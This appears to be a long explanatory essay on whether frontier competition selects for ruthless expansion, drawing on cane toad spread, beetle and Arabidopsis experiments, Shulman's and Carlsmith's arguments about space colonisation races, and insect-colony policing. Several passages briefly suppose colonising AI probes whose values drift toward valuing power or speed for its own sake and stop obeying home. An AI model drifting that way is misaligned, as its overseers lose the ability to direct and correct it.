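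What descendants inherit affects how far selection can go. If they inherit only fixed habits, such as leaving after 200 years, Hanson expects the model to predict their average behaviour well but not how they respond to crowding or a poor star. If some inherit a determination to win above all else, they can calculate the best response to each situation. He thinks one or two such colonists might suffice, given enough generations. In the worked example, a generation lasts 614 years, so a wave would go through about 160 generations in 100,000 years. Biologists can measure the effects of fewer generations on animals and plants spreading into empty territory.

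## What expanding animal and plant populations select for

Hanson suggested that his analysis of space colonists might also apply to other organisms spreading into empty territory. Biologists who study invasive species can watch such frontiers move, and they have some evidence that selection there favours faster spread. They have also found drawbacks and chance effects that Hanson's equations leave out.

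### How speed builds up at a front

If animals all start from one place and keep moving away from it, only the fastest will be at the outer edge. They mate with each other there, because the slow ones are far behind, and some of their young inherit helpful traits from both parents. The fastest of the young then move ahead and do the same. Shine, Brown and Phillips (2011) call this spatial sorting in *An evolutionary process that assembles phenotypes through space rather than through time*.

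They compare it to a race between rowing boats with randomly chosen crews. After a while, the leading boats have more than their share of good rowers. If the organisers stop the race and randomly swap rowers between boats that are close together, some of the leaders get even better crews, although no rower has improved. Similarly, if one toad moves 20% farther than average each night and another moves on 20% more nights, offspring that inherited both habits would cover 44% more ground than average.

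Natural selection in the usual sense requires a difference in survival or reproduction, but spatial sorting doesn't. To show this, Shine and colleagues simulated a population in which genes for movement had no effect on the number of offspring. After 500 generations in a fixed territory, the frequencies of these genes showed no trend. After 100 generations of expansion, the genes that produced the most movement had become common at the front.

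Fast movers can therefore dominate a frontier without becoming more common in the whole population. In nature, though, the two processes usually work together, because the first animals to reach empty land find more food and fewer rivals.

Sorting can affect any trait that helps an animal move. It might favour boldness, aggression or spending less energy on the immune system. Shine and colleagues suggest that the first people to cross oceans were probably unusually cooperative within their groups, so a frontier needn't favour only unpleasant traits.

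### Australia's cane toads

In 1935, people brought cane toads, a South American species, from Hawai'i to north-eastern Australia to eat crop pests. The toads then spread west through the Australian tropics, at first by less than 15 km a year and later by more than 50, according to Shine, Alford and colleagues (2021) in *Increased rates of dispersal of free-ranging cane toads*. They combined 44 radio-tracking studies of 650 toads and found that the average distance a toad moved each day had risen from about 20 metres to 200. A toad that moved 200 metres in the same direction every day would cover 73 km in a year, so toads at the front must keep mostly to one direction.

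Toads move little in French Guiana, which is part of their native range, and in Hawai'i and the parts of eastern Australia they reached first. This suggests that toads at the front became more mobile, not that toads elsewhere slowed down after settling.

Phillips and colleagues reported in 2006 that long-legged toads were unusually common at the front of the expansion. Hudson, Brown and Shine measured over 3,000 toads from 67 sites for *It is lonely at the front* (2016) and found a more complicated pattern. Relative to body size, legs were shortest where toads had arrived 11 to 20 years earlier, and longer both at the front and in the oldest populations. Females' legs were longest at the front, while males' legs were longest in the oldest populations. Toads raised in captivity showed similar differences between regions, which points to a genetic cause. But the heritability of the limb measurements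 was only 2% to 17%, so most of the variation between individuals was not inherited.

Changes in behaviour and stamina may have mattered more. Llewelyn, Phillips and colleagues (2010), in *Locomotor performance in an invasive species*, found that frontier toads had more endurance than toads from a long-settled area but were no faster. Frontier toads also moved more often and followed straighter paths. The radio-tracking data suggest that toads first stopped returning to the same shelter each day, and only later began to travel farther each night. All cane toads can make long journeys when conditions allow, but those at the front consistently do. Hudson, McCurry and colleagues (2016) report in *Constructing an Invasion Machine* that the offspring of frontier toads inherit this tendency.

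The toads did not speed up everywhere. The front moving south along Australia's east coast advances by less than 10 km a year, probably because the nights there are too cold for the toads. In Hawai'i there was much less empty habitat, and porous volcanic soil makes long journeys risky.

### What speed costs the toads

In 2007, researchers reported that spinal arthritis was common in frontier toads, especially large ones with long legs, and blamed the strain of fast travel. *Spinal arthritis in cane toads across the Australian landscape* (Bower, Yasumiba and colleagues, 2018) challenged this with a study of 2,415 toads, in which the disease was more closely linked to tropical latitudes than to how recently toads had arrived.

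The two teams then reanalysed the data together in Brown, Schwarzkopf and colleagues (2019), *Spinal arthritis in invasive cane toads is linked to rate of dispersal*. They replaced the date when toads reached each site with the speed of the front at that time, because toads at the southern front had arrived recently but spread slowly. The new analysis supported both sides, since arthritis was more common in the tropics and in populations founded by fast-moving toads. It was also more common in larger toads. The teams don't know why arthritis is more common in the tropics, but the bacteria involved may do better there.

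Fast-moving toads also die at a higher rate and seem to reproduce less. Kelehear and Shine (2020), in *Tradeoffs between dispersal and reproduction at an invasion front of cane toads*, dissected more than 1,200 toads from one site and found that those with longer legs and narrower heads, a build suited to travel, had smaller testes or ovaries.

A frontier population can give up only a limited amount. *Anomalous invasion dynamics due to dispersal polymorphism and dispersal–reproduction trade-offs* gives the example of an infertile strain, which could never advance an invasion even if it travels very well. Hanson's colonists face the same limit, since each colony has to replace itself.

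### Experiments with evolution switched off

The toads crossed Australia only once, and conditions changed along the way, so it is hard to know how much of the acceleration came from evolution. Three teams tested evolution's effect on the speed of spread by letting populations expand through rows of small habitats while preventing some of the populations from evolving.

In *Rapid evolution of dispersal ability makes biological invasions faster and more variable*, Ochocki and Miller (2017) put bean beetles in a row of dishes joined by short tubes, with seven black-eyed peas in each dish. Every generation, the beetles had two hours to move. In nine of the eighteen populations, the researchers then shuffled the beetles at random among the dishes, keeping the number of males and females in each dish the same. This left the front where it was, but the beetles there were no longer the ones that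 had travelled farthest.

Weiss-Lehman, Hufbauer and Melbourne (2017), in *Rapid trait evolution drives increased speed and variance in experimental range expansions*, shuffled flour beetles in much the same way. Williams, Kendall and Levine (2016), in *Rapid evolution accelerates plant population spread in fragmented experimental landscapes*, grew 14 strains of the small plant *Arabidopsis* in rows of pots. The rows had either no gaps or gaps up to 12 times the average distance a seed travelled. In the comparison groups, they replaced each generation's seedlings with plants drawn at random from the original seed mix.

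| Experiment | Generations | Effect of evolution on spread | Effect on variation between populations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bean beetles (Ochocki and Miller) | 10 | 8.9% farther | Variance in speed 41 times as large |
| Flour beetles (Weiss-Lehman and colleagues) | 8 | 6% faster | Variance in distance almost doubled |
| *Arabidopsis*, no gaps (Williams and colleagues) | 6 | 11% farther | Reduced |
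| *Arabidopsis*, widest gaps | 6 | 200% farther | Reduced |

Evolution sped up the average advance in every case, although the 11% difference for plants without gaps was only marginally significant. The effects were mostly small, but the experiments lasted only six to ten generations, while the toads have had dozens.

The bean beetle populations that were free to evolve varied widely around their average speed. A 41-fold increase in variance means that their speeds were spread over a range about six times as wide, and they included the two slowest populations of all.

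In the flour beetles, two changes pulled in opposite directions. Beetles from the edge were more likely to move when uncrowded than beetles from the middle of the range, by 92%. Yet their populations grew 9.9% more slowly than the shuffled ones. A standard formula for the speed of a spreading population is

speed = 2√(*rD*),

where *r* is its growth rate when uncrowded and *D* measures how quickly individuals spread out. If *D* rose by 44% and *r* fell by 10%, the front would speed up by only about 14%. Using the traits they had measured, Weiss-Lehman and colleagues calculated a maximum gain of 13%, which fits the 6% they observed.

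The plants are the closest parallel to Hanson's colonists, who must cross wide gaps between stars. As the gaps between pots grew from 4 to 12 times the average distance a seed travels, populations that couldn't evolve spread more slowly, but those that could kept up their speed. Taller plants with farther-flying seeds became more common at the front as the gaps widened. Plants that competed well in crowded pots also became more common, whatever the size of the gaps. Competing well probably helped more in patchy landscapes, where a pot has to fill up with plants before a seed is likely to get across. Wide gaps can favor building up a strong colony as well as moving on quickly.

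### Harmful mutations at the edge

The flour beetles' slower growth may have arisen by chance rather than as a trade-off for moving farther, since the two traits were hardly correlated. The likely cause is gene surfing, in which a gene becomes common because its carriers happen to be at the front.

Suppose one in 200 copies of a gene is harmful, and two beetles start a new colony. They carry four copies between them. If one of these is the harmful version, its frequency in the new colony starts at 25%, and natural selection has little time to remove it before the next pair of founders moves on. Over many such steps, harmful mutations can accumulate at the edge of the expanding population, a buildup biologists call expansion load.

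*Dissection of the mutation accumulation process during bacterial range expansions* reports that experiments on spreading *E. coli* confirmed that harmful mutations build up during expansion, although bacteria can also evolve to spread faster. *Demographic history shaped geographical patterns of deleterious mutation load* found traces of this buildup in a Pacific salmon that recolonised rivers after the last ice age. Fish farther from the likely starting point carried no more harmful mutations in total, but they more often had two copies of the same one, which is when a recessive mutation does its damage. Distance explained only about 13% of the variation. In the simulations in *Mutation load dynamics during environmentally-driven range shifts*, some populations died out before they finished crossing the landscape.

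### What happens once the front has passed

In *After the games are over*, Perkins, Boettiger and Phillips (2016) asked whether fast movers keep the territory behind the front in the longer term. They modelled a slow type and a fast type spreading together from one place. In one version of the model, offspring always resemble their parents, as clones would.

If the fast type has no disadvantage, it reaches distant places first and fills them. Slow arrivals then have no room to grow, so the fast type permanently holds a larger share of the whole territory than it started with. It gains more if the territory is larger or its speed advantage is greater.

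If being fast makes an animal a slightly worse competitor when crowded, however, the slow type gradually takes over everywhere, including places the fast type reached first. A disadvantage that affects only growth in uncrowded places has much less effect, because it stops mattering once those places are full.

Cane toads seem to follow the second pattern. At Kelehear and Shine's study site, toads that travelled less and invested more in reproduction became increasingly common within three years of the first arrivals. Among bluebirds, aggressive males spread into new areas, but within a few generations less aggressive birds that put more effort into raising their young replaced them. However, Perkins and colleagues warn that their model could take a very long time to reach its final state.

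Hanson listed, as a problem for later research, how colonists' wants change once they are far behind the front. The toads make it plausible that habits from the race could fade there. But slow toads can replace fast ones because toads die and leave room for others. Colonists who never died and could hold a star system using few resources would be much harder to replace, even if they had become poor competitors in every other way.

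### Colonists that copy themselves and plan

Sorting by position should work on anything that moves and passes on its habits, whether or not it has genes. But exact copies don't mate, so a digital frontier would lack the mixing that lets each generation of toads outdo its parents. The *Arabidopsis* strains were close to this because the plants fertilise themselves and produce near-clones. Ochocki and Miller suggest that in such populations the fastest lineage takes over the front, which would explain why evolution made the plants' spread more predictable and the beetles' less so.

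A front of clones can't get faster than its fastest original member unless new designs appear. Planning agents could overcome this limit by combining the best features of several ships. In Hanson's model everyone already has much the same ships, so selection would act mainly on differences in strategy, including how much each lineage is willing to give up for speed.

Expansion load should matter much less, because software can detect and correct copying errors. Luck could still have lasting effects, as it did in the rows of pots without gaps, where strains that got ahead by chance tended to stay ahead. If the first ship into a large region carried colonists with an unusual taste in music, that taste could spread across hundreds of stars even though it hadn't helped anyone reach them.

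Unlike toads, colonists who plan could also foresee harms like arthritis, and they could agree to slow down if they found a way to enforce the agreement. Or they could travel fast at the front and deliberately change their habits once they stopped, instead of waiting for selection to change them.

The number of generations may matter more than any of this. Sandberg points out that Hanson's colonists make short hops, which gives selection many generations to act, whereas ships that cross very long distances in one flight would need only a few generations. Six generations were enough to change which plants led the advance, but that plant population started with 14 strains. If one fairly uniform civilisation settled distant galaxies directly, in one or two launches, selection would have little variation to work with and only a few generations to act.

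## Whether ruthless colonisers would outrun benevolent ones

In 2012, Shulman made a wider case against a ruthless future in space. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations starting to colonise an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians turn star systems into great numbers of rich, happy lives. The Locusts, like Carlsmith's, want only to expand, and they produce few lives or bad ones. If Locusts always ended up with nearly everything, nobody could do much to prevent the loss. But if the two sides split the universe evenly and wasted nothing, the result could be half as good as if the Eudaimonians had all of it.

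Shulman expects a nearly even split between the Eudaimonians and the Locusts, because the Eudaimonians can wait to create good lives until they have reached the most distant galaxies they can get to. Until then, their ships fly as fast as the Locusts' ships, build copies of themselves at each stop and move on.

### What good intentions weigh

A Eudaimonian ship has to carry instructions for what to do after the race, which a Locust ship doesn't need. Both ships need an artificial intelligence, star charts and a library of technology, which might fill many exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). Shulman thinks the extra instructions might add a billionth to this. They could describe the good lives in detail, or just tell the ship to obey later orders from home. Engines, fuel and factories would weigh far more than the memory, so he suggests the instructions might slow a ship by only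 one part in a trillion.

Figures in *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013), a study of how a civilisation could reach other galaxies, support this guess. Armstrong and Sandberg assume a 30-gram self-copying machine and note that DNA can store about 9 × 10^20 bits per gram. At that density, a gigabyte of instructions would weigh about nine trillionths of a gram, or a third of a trillionth of the machine's mass.

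A ship that is slower by one part in a trillion falls 0.01 light-years behind over ten billion light-years, which is less than four days' flight at close to the speed of light. Shulman expects ordinary bad luck, such as a meteorite or an awkward gap between stars, to matter more. A ship that is 1% slower would fall 100 million light-years behind, about a thousand times the width of the Milky Way.

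A slower civilisation can lose far more than these distances suggest, because a faster one can go around it. Suppose both sides start at the same moment from homes ten light-years apart, all ships fly in straight lines, and each system goes to whoever arrives first. The slower side then gets only a sphere around its home with a radius of about *D*/(2*p*), where *D* is the distance between the homes and *p* is the speed penalty.

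| Speed penalty | Distance behind after 10 billion light-years | Radius of the slower side's territory |
|---|---|---|
| One part in a trillion | 0.01 light-years | 5 trillion light-years |
| One part in a billion | 10 light-years | 5 billion light-years |
| One part in a million | 10,000 light-years | 5 million light-years |
| 1% | 100 million light-years | 500 light-years |

The largest of these spheres is so much bigger than the reachable universe that the border would be almost flat, and each side would get about half. With a penalty of one part in a billion, the slower side would get only about 3% of the reachable universe. With a 1% penalty, it would be stuck in a small part of one galaxy. Shulman's argument therefore works only if the penalty is extremely small.

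A head start can make up for slightly slower ships. If the Eudaimonians' ships were slower by one part in a billion but left ten years earlier, they would stay ahead for ten billion light-years. If they were 1% slower, they would have to leave 100 million years earlier to stay ahead over the same distance.

### Patience that lasts billions of years

Hanson, whose own model allows some colonists to stay behind and develop their systems, broadly agreed with Shulman's argument in a comment. He said that a side that controls much of the early frontier can end up with much of the resources left unburned, provided it competes as hard as its rivals and uses its systems for other things only when they are too far behind the frontier to affect the race. But he warned that this takes a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem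 from finding a human with that much patience.

The programming would also have to survive being copied, but software can correct errors by comparing several copies. Suppose a ship keeps three copies of its instructions, and each bit has a one-in-a-million chance of changing between checks. A majority vote gets a given bit wrong only if it has changed in at least two copies, which happens about three times in a trillion.

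This protects the wording of the instructions, but a mind that keeps learning for billions of years could still change how it interprets them. It might also start to value speed for its own sake. Carlsmith suggested in a 2025 talk that competition could favour this kind of change, because agents that value power or growth in itself may pursue it harder.

Another reader of Shulman's argument asked why anyone would spend resources to give the probes a benevolent purpose when they would gain nothing from it. Shulman answered that the first launches would need a huge effort, and that few people would support a plan to spread Locusts. Probes with a purpose could at least offer their backers protection, scientific information or a future they liked.

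### The edge of the reachable universe

Cosmic expansion limits how far colonisers can race. Ord (2021) calculates in *The Edges of Our Universe* that light leaving Earth today can only ever reach galaxies now within 16.5 billion light-years, because the expansion of space is accelerating. If the race could continue forever, even the smallest speed penalty would eventually be decisive. After a trillion trillion light-years, a ship slower by one part in a trillion would be a trillion light-years behind.

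About 20 billion galaxies lie within that limit. A ship that keeps up a tenth of the speed of light can reach only a tenth as far, and so only a thousandth of the volume.

A civilisation without rivals has little reason to hurry. Ord estimates that each year of delay puts about three more galaxies out of reach, or one part in five billion of those still reachable. Waiting a million years would lose about 0.02% of them, and waiting a billion years would lose about 20%. A year's delay would be worthwhile if it made the ships faster by one part in five billion. A lone civilisation with ships 1% slower than the best possible would lose about 3% of the reachable volume. In the example above, the side with ships 1% slower lost almost everything because it was racing a faster rival.

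After about 150 billion years, the expansion of the universe will have cut the Milky Way and its 54 companion galaxies off from all other galaxy groups. Other groups will become isolated at around the same time. Locusts in one group could then no longer invade another, though they could still fight over their own group.

Ord stresses that these limits assume the standard model of cosmology, in which the universe's expansion keeps accelerating. Without that acceleration, there might be no limit to how far colonisers could reach, and tiny differences in speed would have much longer to add up.

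### Flying straight to every galaxy

Colonists may also need very few generations to settle everything they can reach. Armstrong and Sandberg propose that machines take Mercury apart and turn it into a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun, which they calculate would take about 31 years. The collectors would then power launchers that send ships directly to every galaxy within range. The table shows three versions of this plan, which differ mainly in how the ships slow down.

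| Launch speed, as a share of light speed | Means of braking | Mass of each ship | Galaxies within range | Ships sent to each | Time to collect the energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Nuclear fission | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 2 | 30 minutes |
| 80% | Nuclear fusion | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 2 | 6 hours |
| 99% | Antimatter | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 40 | 2.3 hours |

These totals are lower than Ord's partly because they include only bright galaxies, and partly because the ships coast and gradually slow down. If the self-copying machine had to weigh 500 tonnes instead of 30 grams, collecting the energy would take roughly 900 to 11,400 years, still very short compared with the flights.

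Each machine would build its own collectors on arrival and send ships to all the stars in its new galaxy at almost the same time. Nearly every star could therefore have settlers after two or three generations. Armstrong and Sandberg offer this as a reply to Hanson, whose colonists spread in short hops, so that selection can act over many generations.

Suppose that 1% of the first settlements are ruthless, and each founds twice as many new settlements as a kinder one. After two generations, about 4% of settlements are ruthless. They become the majority after seven generations, whereas the wave of short hops in the earlier example went through about 160 generations in 100,000 years.

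With so little selection along the way, the outcome depends much more on who launches first and what they want. Cheap launches could help Locusts, because a small group of them could afford one. Armstrong and Sandberg expect that small groups, including religious movements, utilitarians and people escaping a dominant power, would eventually be able to afford their own.

Their plan is most vulnerable to dust and to inefficient rockets. For the longest flights at 99% of the speed of light, they calculate that about 31 ships must leave for one to arrive, which they round up to 40. The number rises exponentially with the amount of dangerous dust, so ten times as much dust would require about 700 trillion ships. Colonists would then have to fly more slowly, improve their shielding or make shorter hops, and shorter hops would again take many generations, as in Hanson's model.

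One critic argues that ships that stay inactive until they land would lose the race. A probe that lands in one place needs tens of thousands of years to spread through a galaxy the size of the Milky Way. If later ships could collect material and multiply during the flight, they could arrive everywhere in the galaxy at once. Even if they left 10,000 years after the first probe, they might claim most of the galaxy first. The critic fears that such ships would burn much of the matter along their way for fuel.

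A reader of this argument pointed out that a ship collecting material along the way would have to either use an enormous amount of energy to bring that material up to its own speed, or stop and start again. Detours to find material could also take more time than the extra speed saved. Going from 99% to 99.9% of the speed of light takes about three and a half times as much energy and makes a ship only 0.9% faster.

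### Copying a rival's strategy

Shulman's plan depends on good agents being able to copy whatever works for their rivals. Paul Christiano (2019) named this idea in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, a post on an AI research forum. If a hundred people own equal shares of the world's wealth and one finds a way to double their own holdings, the others can do the same, and everyone's share stays at 1%.

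The name comes from a proof about games like noughts and crosses, in which an extra move never hurts. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could make any opening move and then follow the same strategy. Both players would then win, which is impossible, so the second player can't have such a strategy. The proof depends on both players having the same moves and the same goal, but real rivals may differ in both.

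In the same post, Christiano suggests considering only the part of each agent's preferences that concerns the long term, an idea he discussed in a 2013 essay, *Why might the future be good?* People who care mostly about the present have less influence on the distant future, so a rival that cares only about the distant future may gain a one-time advantage. He thinks the basic argument still holds. In the comments, Wei Dai replied that people could still lose much of the universe's potential value through a one-time advantage of this kind. He also doubted that people could copy a strategy too subtle for them to understand.

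### The price of matching a Locust

Carlsmith lists several ways the assumption could fail, and worries most about wasteful burning. For example, colonists who reach a new galaxy might be able to burn all of it to travel 1% faster to the next. Locusts would do this immediately, but colonists who wanted to live in the galaxy would hate to, and so would a machine that wanted to turn it into paperclips.

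Shulman accepts that the Eudaimonians would burn resources too, as long as this increased the total they could eventually turn into good lives. As the universe filled up, extra speed would bring them less and less, so they would stop burning well before they settled the last systems.

A simple game from an online debate about Hanson's model shows how much the burning could waste. Two players each own half a galaxy and compete for a second, empty one. Each decides how much of its own half to burn, and wins a share of the second galaxy equal to its share of the total burned. If both want to end up with as much as possible, each does best by burning a quarter of a galaxy. The game can be extended by replacing one player with a Locust that burns everything it has.

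| Opponent | Amount burned | Amount kept | Amount won | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another builder, with an agreement not to race | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Another builder, without an agreement | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| A Locust | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.59 |

The builder could copy the Locust and burn its whole half, but it would end up with only 0.50 galaxies. It does better by letting the Locust win most of the new galaxy because, unlike the Locust, it cares about what the burning destroys.

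The game assumes that burning more resources always wins more, which may be false near the speed of light. One participant in the same debate had once thought that an uncoordinated race would probably waste most of a galaxy's resources, but had since lowered that probability to about 30%. Extra energy adds little speed, faster ships need more protection, and a star's energy is hard to use up quickly. The participant still thought that nobody had a strong argument either way. Another replied that racers could use their resources for more ships, or for warships, instead of speed.

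Carlsmith's other examples don't depend on burning galaxies:

- **Moral constraints.** A ruthless side can lie, steal and break agreements. The best strategy might even require suffering or tyranny, which a good agent would count as a loss in itself.
- **Vulnerable people.** Benevolent agents may have to protect fragile biological humans, which gives their enemies an easy target.
- **Less reflection.** An agent that never asks whether it is making a mistake can act sooner.
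- **Indifference to changing values.** An agent that doesn't care what its successors want saves the cost of keeping them loyal.
- **Persuasion.** Some values may be easier to spread than others, whether or not they are good.

Several of these disadvantages might be small in a race between galaxies. Defending one inhabited solar system would take a small share of the resources of a civilisation that owned millions of others. Ships could leave before people had decided what a good future was, if they carried orders to claim empty systems and wait for further instructions. But people would need to be sure that the ships would still obey them, and that claiming the systems wouldn't do irreversible harm.

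Moral constraints are harder to postpone. If the fastest control software suffered, sending out billions of copies would cause suffering long before the colonisers created any good lives. Shulman thinks this harm would be small compared with what came later, because the ships would be mostly engines, fuel and shielding, with little room for computation. Someone who thinks it is wrong to cause suffering for a later benefit would still object.

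### Whether settlers could hold what they reached

Arriving first is worth much less if somebody else can take the system afterwards. If space warfare favours defenders, Eudaimonians could secure their territory with few resources and spend the rest on good lives. If it favours attackers, Eudaimonians might have to keep arming for as long as any Locusts could reach them, while Locusts would be willing to build weapons forever.

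Carlsmith concluded that the best futures would require people to limit competition a good deal, at least from agents like Locusts. A commenter on his talk disagreed. The commenter thinks there is about an 80% chance that defence has the advantage in most respects, so letting Locusts compete freely would lose about 20% of the future's value in expectation. The main reason, which Hanson also gave, is that attackers have to travel a long way.

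The 20% figure is based on losing everything if attackers have the advantage and nothing if defenders do. But strong defences would protect Locusts too. If Locusts reached a third of all systems first and kept them, the expected loss would be about 47%, even with the same 80% chance that defenders have the advantage. The writer also accepts that people would want serious safeguards until they knew which side had the advantage.

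Carlsmith is surprised at how confident people are about wars that nobody has fought. The reply also raises doubts. The most efficient structures in space might be very large and unable to dodge, which would make them easy targets. Weapons might also make stars explode or collapse matter into black holes. Worst of all, someone might trigger vacuum decay, a change in the laws of physics that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. The reply puts the chance that this is possible at around 40%, based on what well-informed people had said. It treats vacuum decay as a separate danger because it wouldn't win anyone territory, but vacuum decay could make a well-defended system worthless.

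A recent essay on space governance roughly estimates that if two equal stars both had large swarms of solar collectors, a defender using a fifth of its star's energy could hold out against an attacker using all of the other star's, and that the defender's advantage might be as high as 20 to 1. Clouds of debris could give early warning of incoming weapons, and the defender could repair damage with local materials. If the stars were 100 light-years apart, the attacker would see the defences as they had been a century earlier. Even after destroying the collectors, the attacker would still have to occupy the system and keep it.

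At five to one, a defender is safe from one equal neighbour but not from six acting together. Locusts might accept heavy losses in such an attack, since the captured star could supply energy for billions of years.

New settlements would be much weaker. The essay supposes that a settlement might need about 20 years to build its first large swarm, and predicts that fighting before then would favour attackers. This poses a problem for Shulman's argument, which implies that the two sides would be almost equally fast. If they launched ships at the same galaxy within a year of each other, the ships could also arrive within about a year, long before either side had defences.

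The same essay divides the competition for the long-term future into three stages: control of Earth, control of the Solar System and control of the galaxy. Its author thinks there is about a 70% chance that the first stage settles the outcome and a 30% chance that the second does, which leaves almost nothing for the third. Solar collectors can power the construction of more collectors, so an early lead grows quickly. In the author's model, a rival starting four years late would have to invest 80 times as much as the leader had, and one starting five years late 150 times as much.

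Readers questioned how much the second stage would add. One argued that rivals with the necessary technology would never let a year pass before starting to grow. Another suspected that economic growth on Earth could give one side a decisive lead before it built anything in space. If either the author or the second reader is right, the values of whoever wins near home may matter more than small differences in how fast colonisers travel between galaxies.

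### Rivals who would accept a deal

In the game with two galaxies, two builders who agree not to race each end up with a whole galaxy instead of three quarters of one. Both would gain by keeping the agreement even if they had different goals, such as filling one galaxy with happy people and the other with paperclips. They would need a way to enforce the agreement over long distances, but both would want to find one.

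Like the earlier investor who cared only about the size of the portfolio, a Locust would refuse, because it values the racing itself. Carlsmith compares cooperating with it to cooperating with a program that always betrays its partner, or with a leopard. Setting a good example won't change its behaviour. An arms treaty has the same problem if the Locust enjoys building weapons.

Some expanders might still be open to a deal. An agent that wanted as much territory as possible but didn't care how quickly it expanded might accept a guaranteed share of the reachable galaxies rather than risk losing a war. An agent that cared mostly about speed but a little about art would also have something to trade. An agent that cared only about consuming resources as fast as possible would not, so the others would have to prevent it from arising, contain it or defend themselves against it.

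## How cells and insect colonies suppress internal competition

The trillions of cells in a human body hardly compete with each other, although their distant ancestors lived alone and competed for food. Cells cannot bargain, so living things may show how to contain rivals that would never agree to a treaty.

In 1995 the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry argued that a small number of major evolutionary transitions had driven the evolution of complex life. In each transition, formerly independent replicators (things that get copied, such as genes or cells) came to reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. Genes joined to form genomes. One single-celled organism took in another, and their descendants became the complex cells of plants and animals. Some of those cells formed bodies, and some insects formed colonies in which most members never breed.

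West, Fisher and colleagues (2015), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*, set two conditions for a completed transition. The parts must be unable to reproduce separately, and conflict between them must be low enough that biologists can treat the whole as one individual. Slime moulds meet neither condition. They live as single cells for many generations, gather into a body only when their environment turns harsh, and include cheats that benefit from the body without contributing their share. *Melipona* bees depend on their colonies but still have internal conflict, because too many of their larvae become queens.

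Cheats are the main obstacle to any transition. A part that benefits from cooperation without contributing to it will multiply faster than its neighbours, as the rats that gave up art did in Alexander's example.

### The relatedness rule

The biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when a gene for helping others can spread. Helping spreads if

rb > c,

where *c* is what the helper loses, *b* is what the recipient gains, both counted in offspring, and *r* is their relatedness, which measures how likely they are to share the gene through common descent. Suppose a bird could give up two offspring of its own and so enable its sister to raise five more. Full sisters have a relatedness of 1/2, so *rb* is 2.5 and helping spreads. Between half-sisters *r* is 1/4, *rb* is only 1.25, and helping dies out.

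Conflict can still arise in this kind of cooperation. Suppose a young bird can either raise two offspring or help its mother raise three more. If the three would be its full siblings, they are as closely related to it as its own offspring, so it does better by helping, which also makes the family one bird larger. If they would be half-siblings, they are only half as closely related to it as its own offspring, so it does better by leaving, even though the family would be larger if it stayed.

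West and colleagues argue that relatedness among members decides which groups become individuals. Insect colonies with permanent non-breeding workers evolved only where offspring stayed to help parents that mated for life or reproduced without sex. Some of these insects now mate with several partners, but they began doing so after colony life was established. A large benefit from cooperating can't make up for low relatedness among members, because their interests would still conflict over how much each contributes.

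### Starting from a single cell

A human body grows from one fertilised egg, so apart from new mutations its cells are genetically identical. A skin cell that dies without descendants can still pass on its genes by helping the body produce eggs or sperm, which carry the same genes.

Growing each body from a single cell also separates cheats from cooperators. Suppose a tenth of all cells are cheats. If each body forms from ten random cells, about 65% of bodies contain at least one cheat, which can multiply by exploiting its neighbours. If each body grows from one cell, 90% of bodies contain no cheats and the other 10% consist entirely of cheats. Those cheats have no cooperators to exploit, and their bodies do badly.

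The historical record closely fits the idea that common descent suppresses competition within a group. Animals, fungi, green plants, red algae and brown algae all grow by daughter cells sticking together. Species whose bodies form when separate cells gather have never become permanently multicellular. The nearest equivalent in an insect colony is a founding queen who has mated once. Shulman's groups of uploads, restarted from one saved state, would take the principle further.

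Partners from different species can't start out identical, but they can be inherited together. Mitochondria, which supply complex cells with energy, descend from free-living bacteria. They can't reproduce outside the cell, and most animals inherit them only from the mother. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, points out that if both parents passed them on, rival mitochondria would probably compete inside the offspring, and nothing would stop harmful mutations from spreading among them.

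### Fair shares for chromosomes

Genes on the same chromosome get copied together, so none can gain by copying itself faster than its neighbours. Sexual reproduction creates another way for a gene to gain at the expense of others, because most animals carry two versions of each chromosome, one from each parent, and put only one into each egg or sperm.

Normally each of an animal's two versions of a gene has a 50% chance of getting into any given egg. A gene can then become more common only by helping the animal have more offspring, which benefits nearly every other gene in the animal too. But a gene that got into 60% of the eggs could spread even if it made the animal slightly less healthy.

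### Setting the germ line apart

The germ line is the line of cells that produces eggs and sperm. Mice and fruit flies set these cells aside early in the embryo. A mutation that makes a liver cell divide too often may kill the animal, but the animal's offspring won't inherit it. Because few cells outside the germ line can become eggs or sperm, a cell there can gain little in the long run by outgrowing its neighbours.

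Organisms can limit competition among their cells without separating reproductive cells from body cells early in development. Plants grow flowers from the same shoot tips that produce their leaves, and they have limited this competition for hundreds of millions of years. Rigid cell walls probably help, since a plant cell that multiplies out of control can't easily move elsewhere in the plant.

### Worker policing in honeybees

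Honeybee workers can't mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. Their queen mates with about ten males, so the workers have many fathers and an average relatedness to each other of only 0.3. A worker has a relatedness of 0.5 to her own son, 0.25 to a son of the queen and about 0.15 to another worker's son. Selection therefore favours workers that lay eggs, but also workers that eat other workers' eggs but not the queen's.

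In *Reproductive conflict in honey bees*, Visscher (1996) used genetic markers to identify who had laid the male eggs in four colonies. Workers had laid about 2.8% of the eggs collected at two-hour intervals, but only 0.3% of those left in the hive overnight. In a separate test, bees removed about 2.6% of the remaining worker-laid eggs every minute, so half were gone in 27 minutes. Allowing for eggs removed before collection, Visscher estimated that workers lay around 7% of male eggs, with a plausible range of 4% to 14%.

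| In a honeybee colony with a queen | Visscher's figure |
|---|---|
| Workers that lay eggs | About 1 in 10,000 |
| Male eggs that workers lay | About 7% |
| Worker-laid eggs that escape policing | Fewer than 1 in 100 |
| Adult males that are workers' sons | About 1 in 1,000 |

In a colony of 35,000 bees, only three or four workers would be laying at any time. Policing workers sometimes eat the queen's eggs by mistake. According to *Killing and replacing queen-laid eggs*, workers removed 9.6% of the queen's eggs in cells for males and 4.1% of those in cells for workers over two days. The queen replaced most of them within three days.

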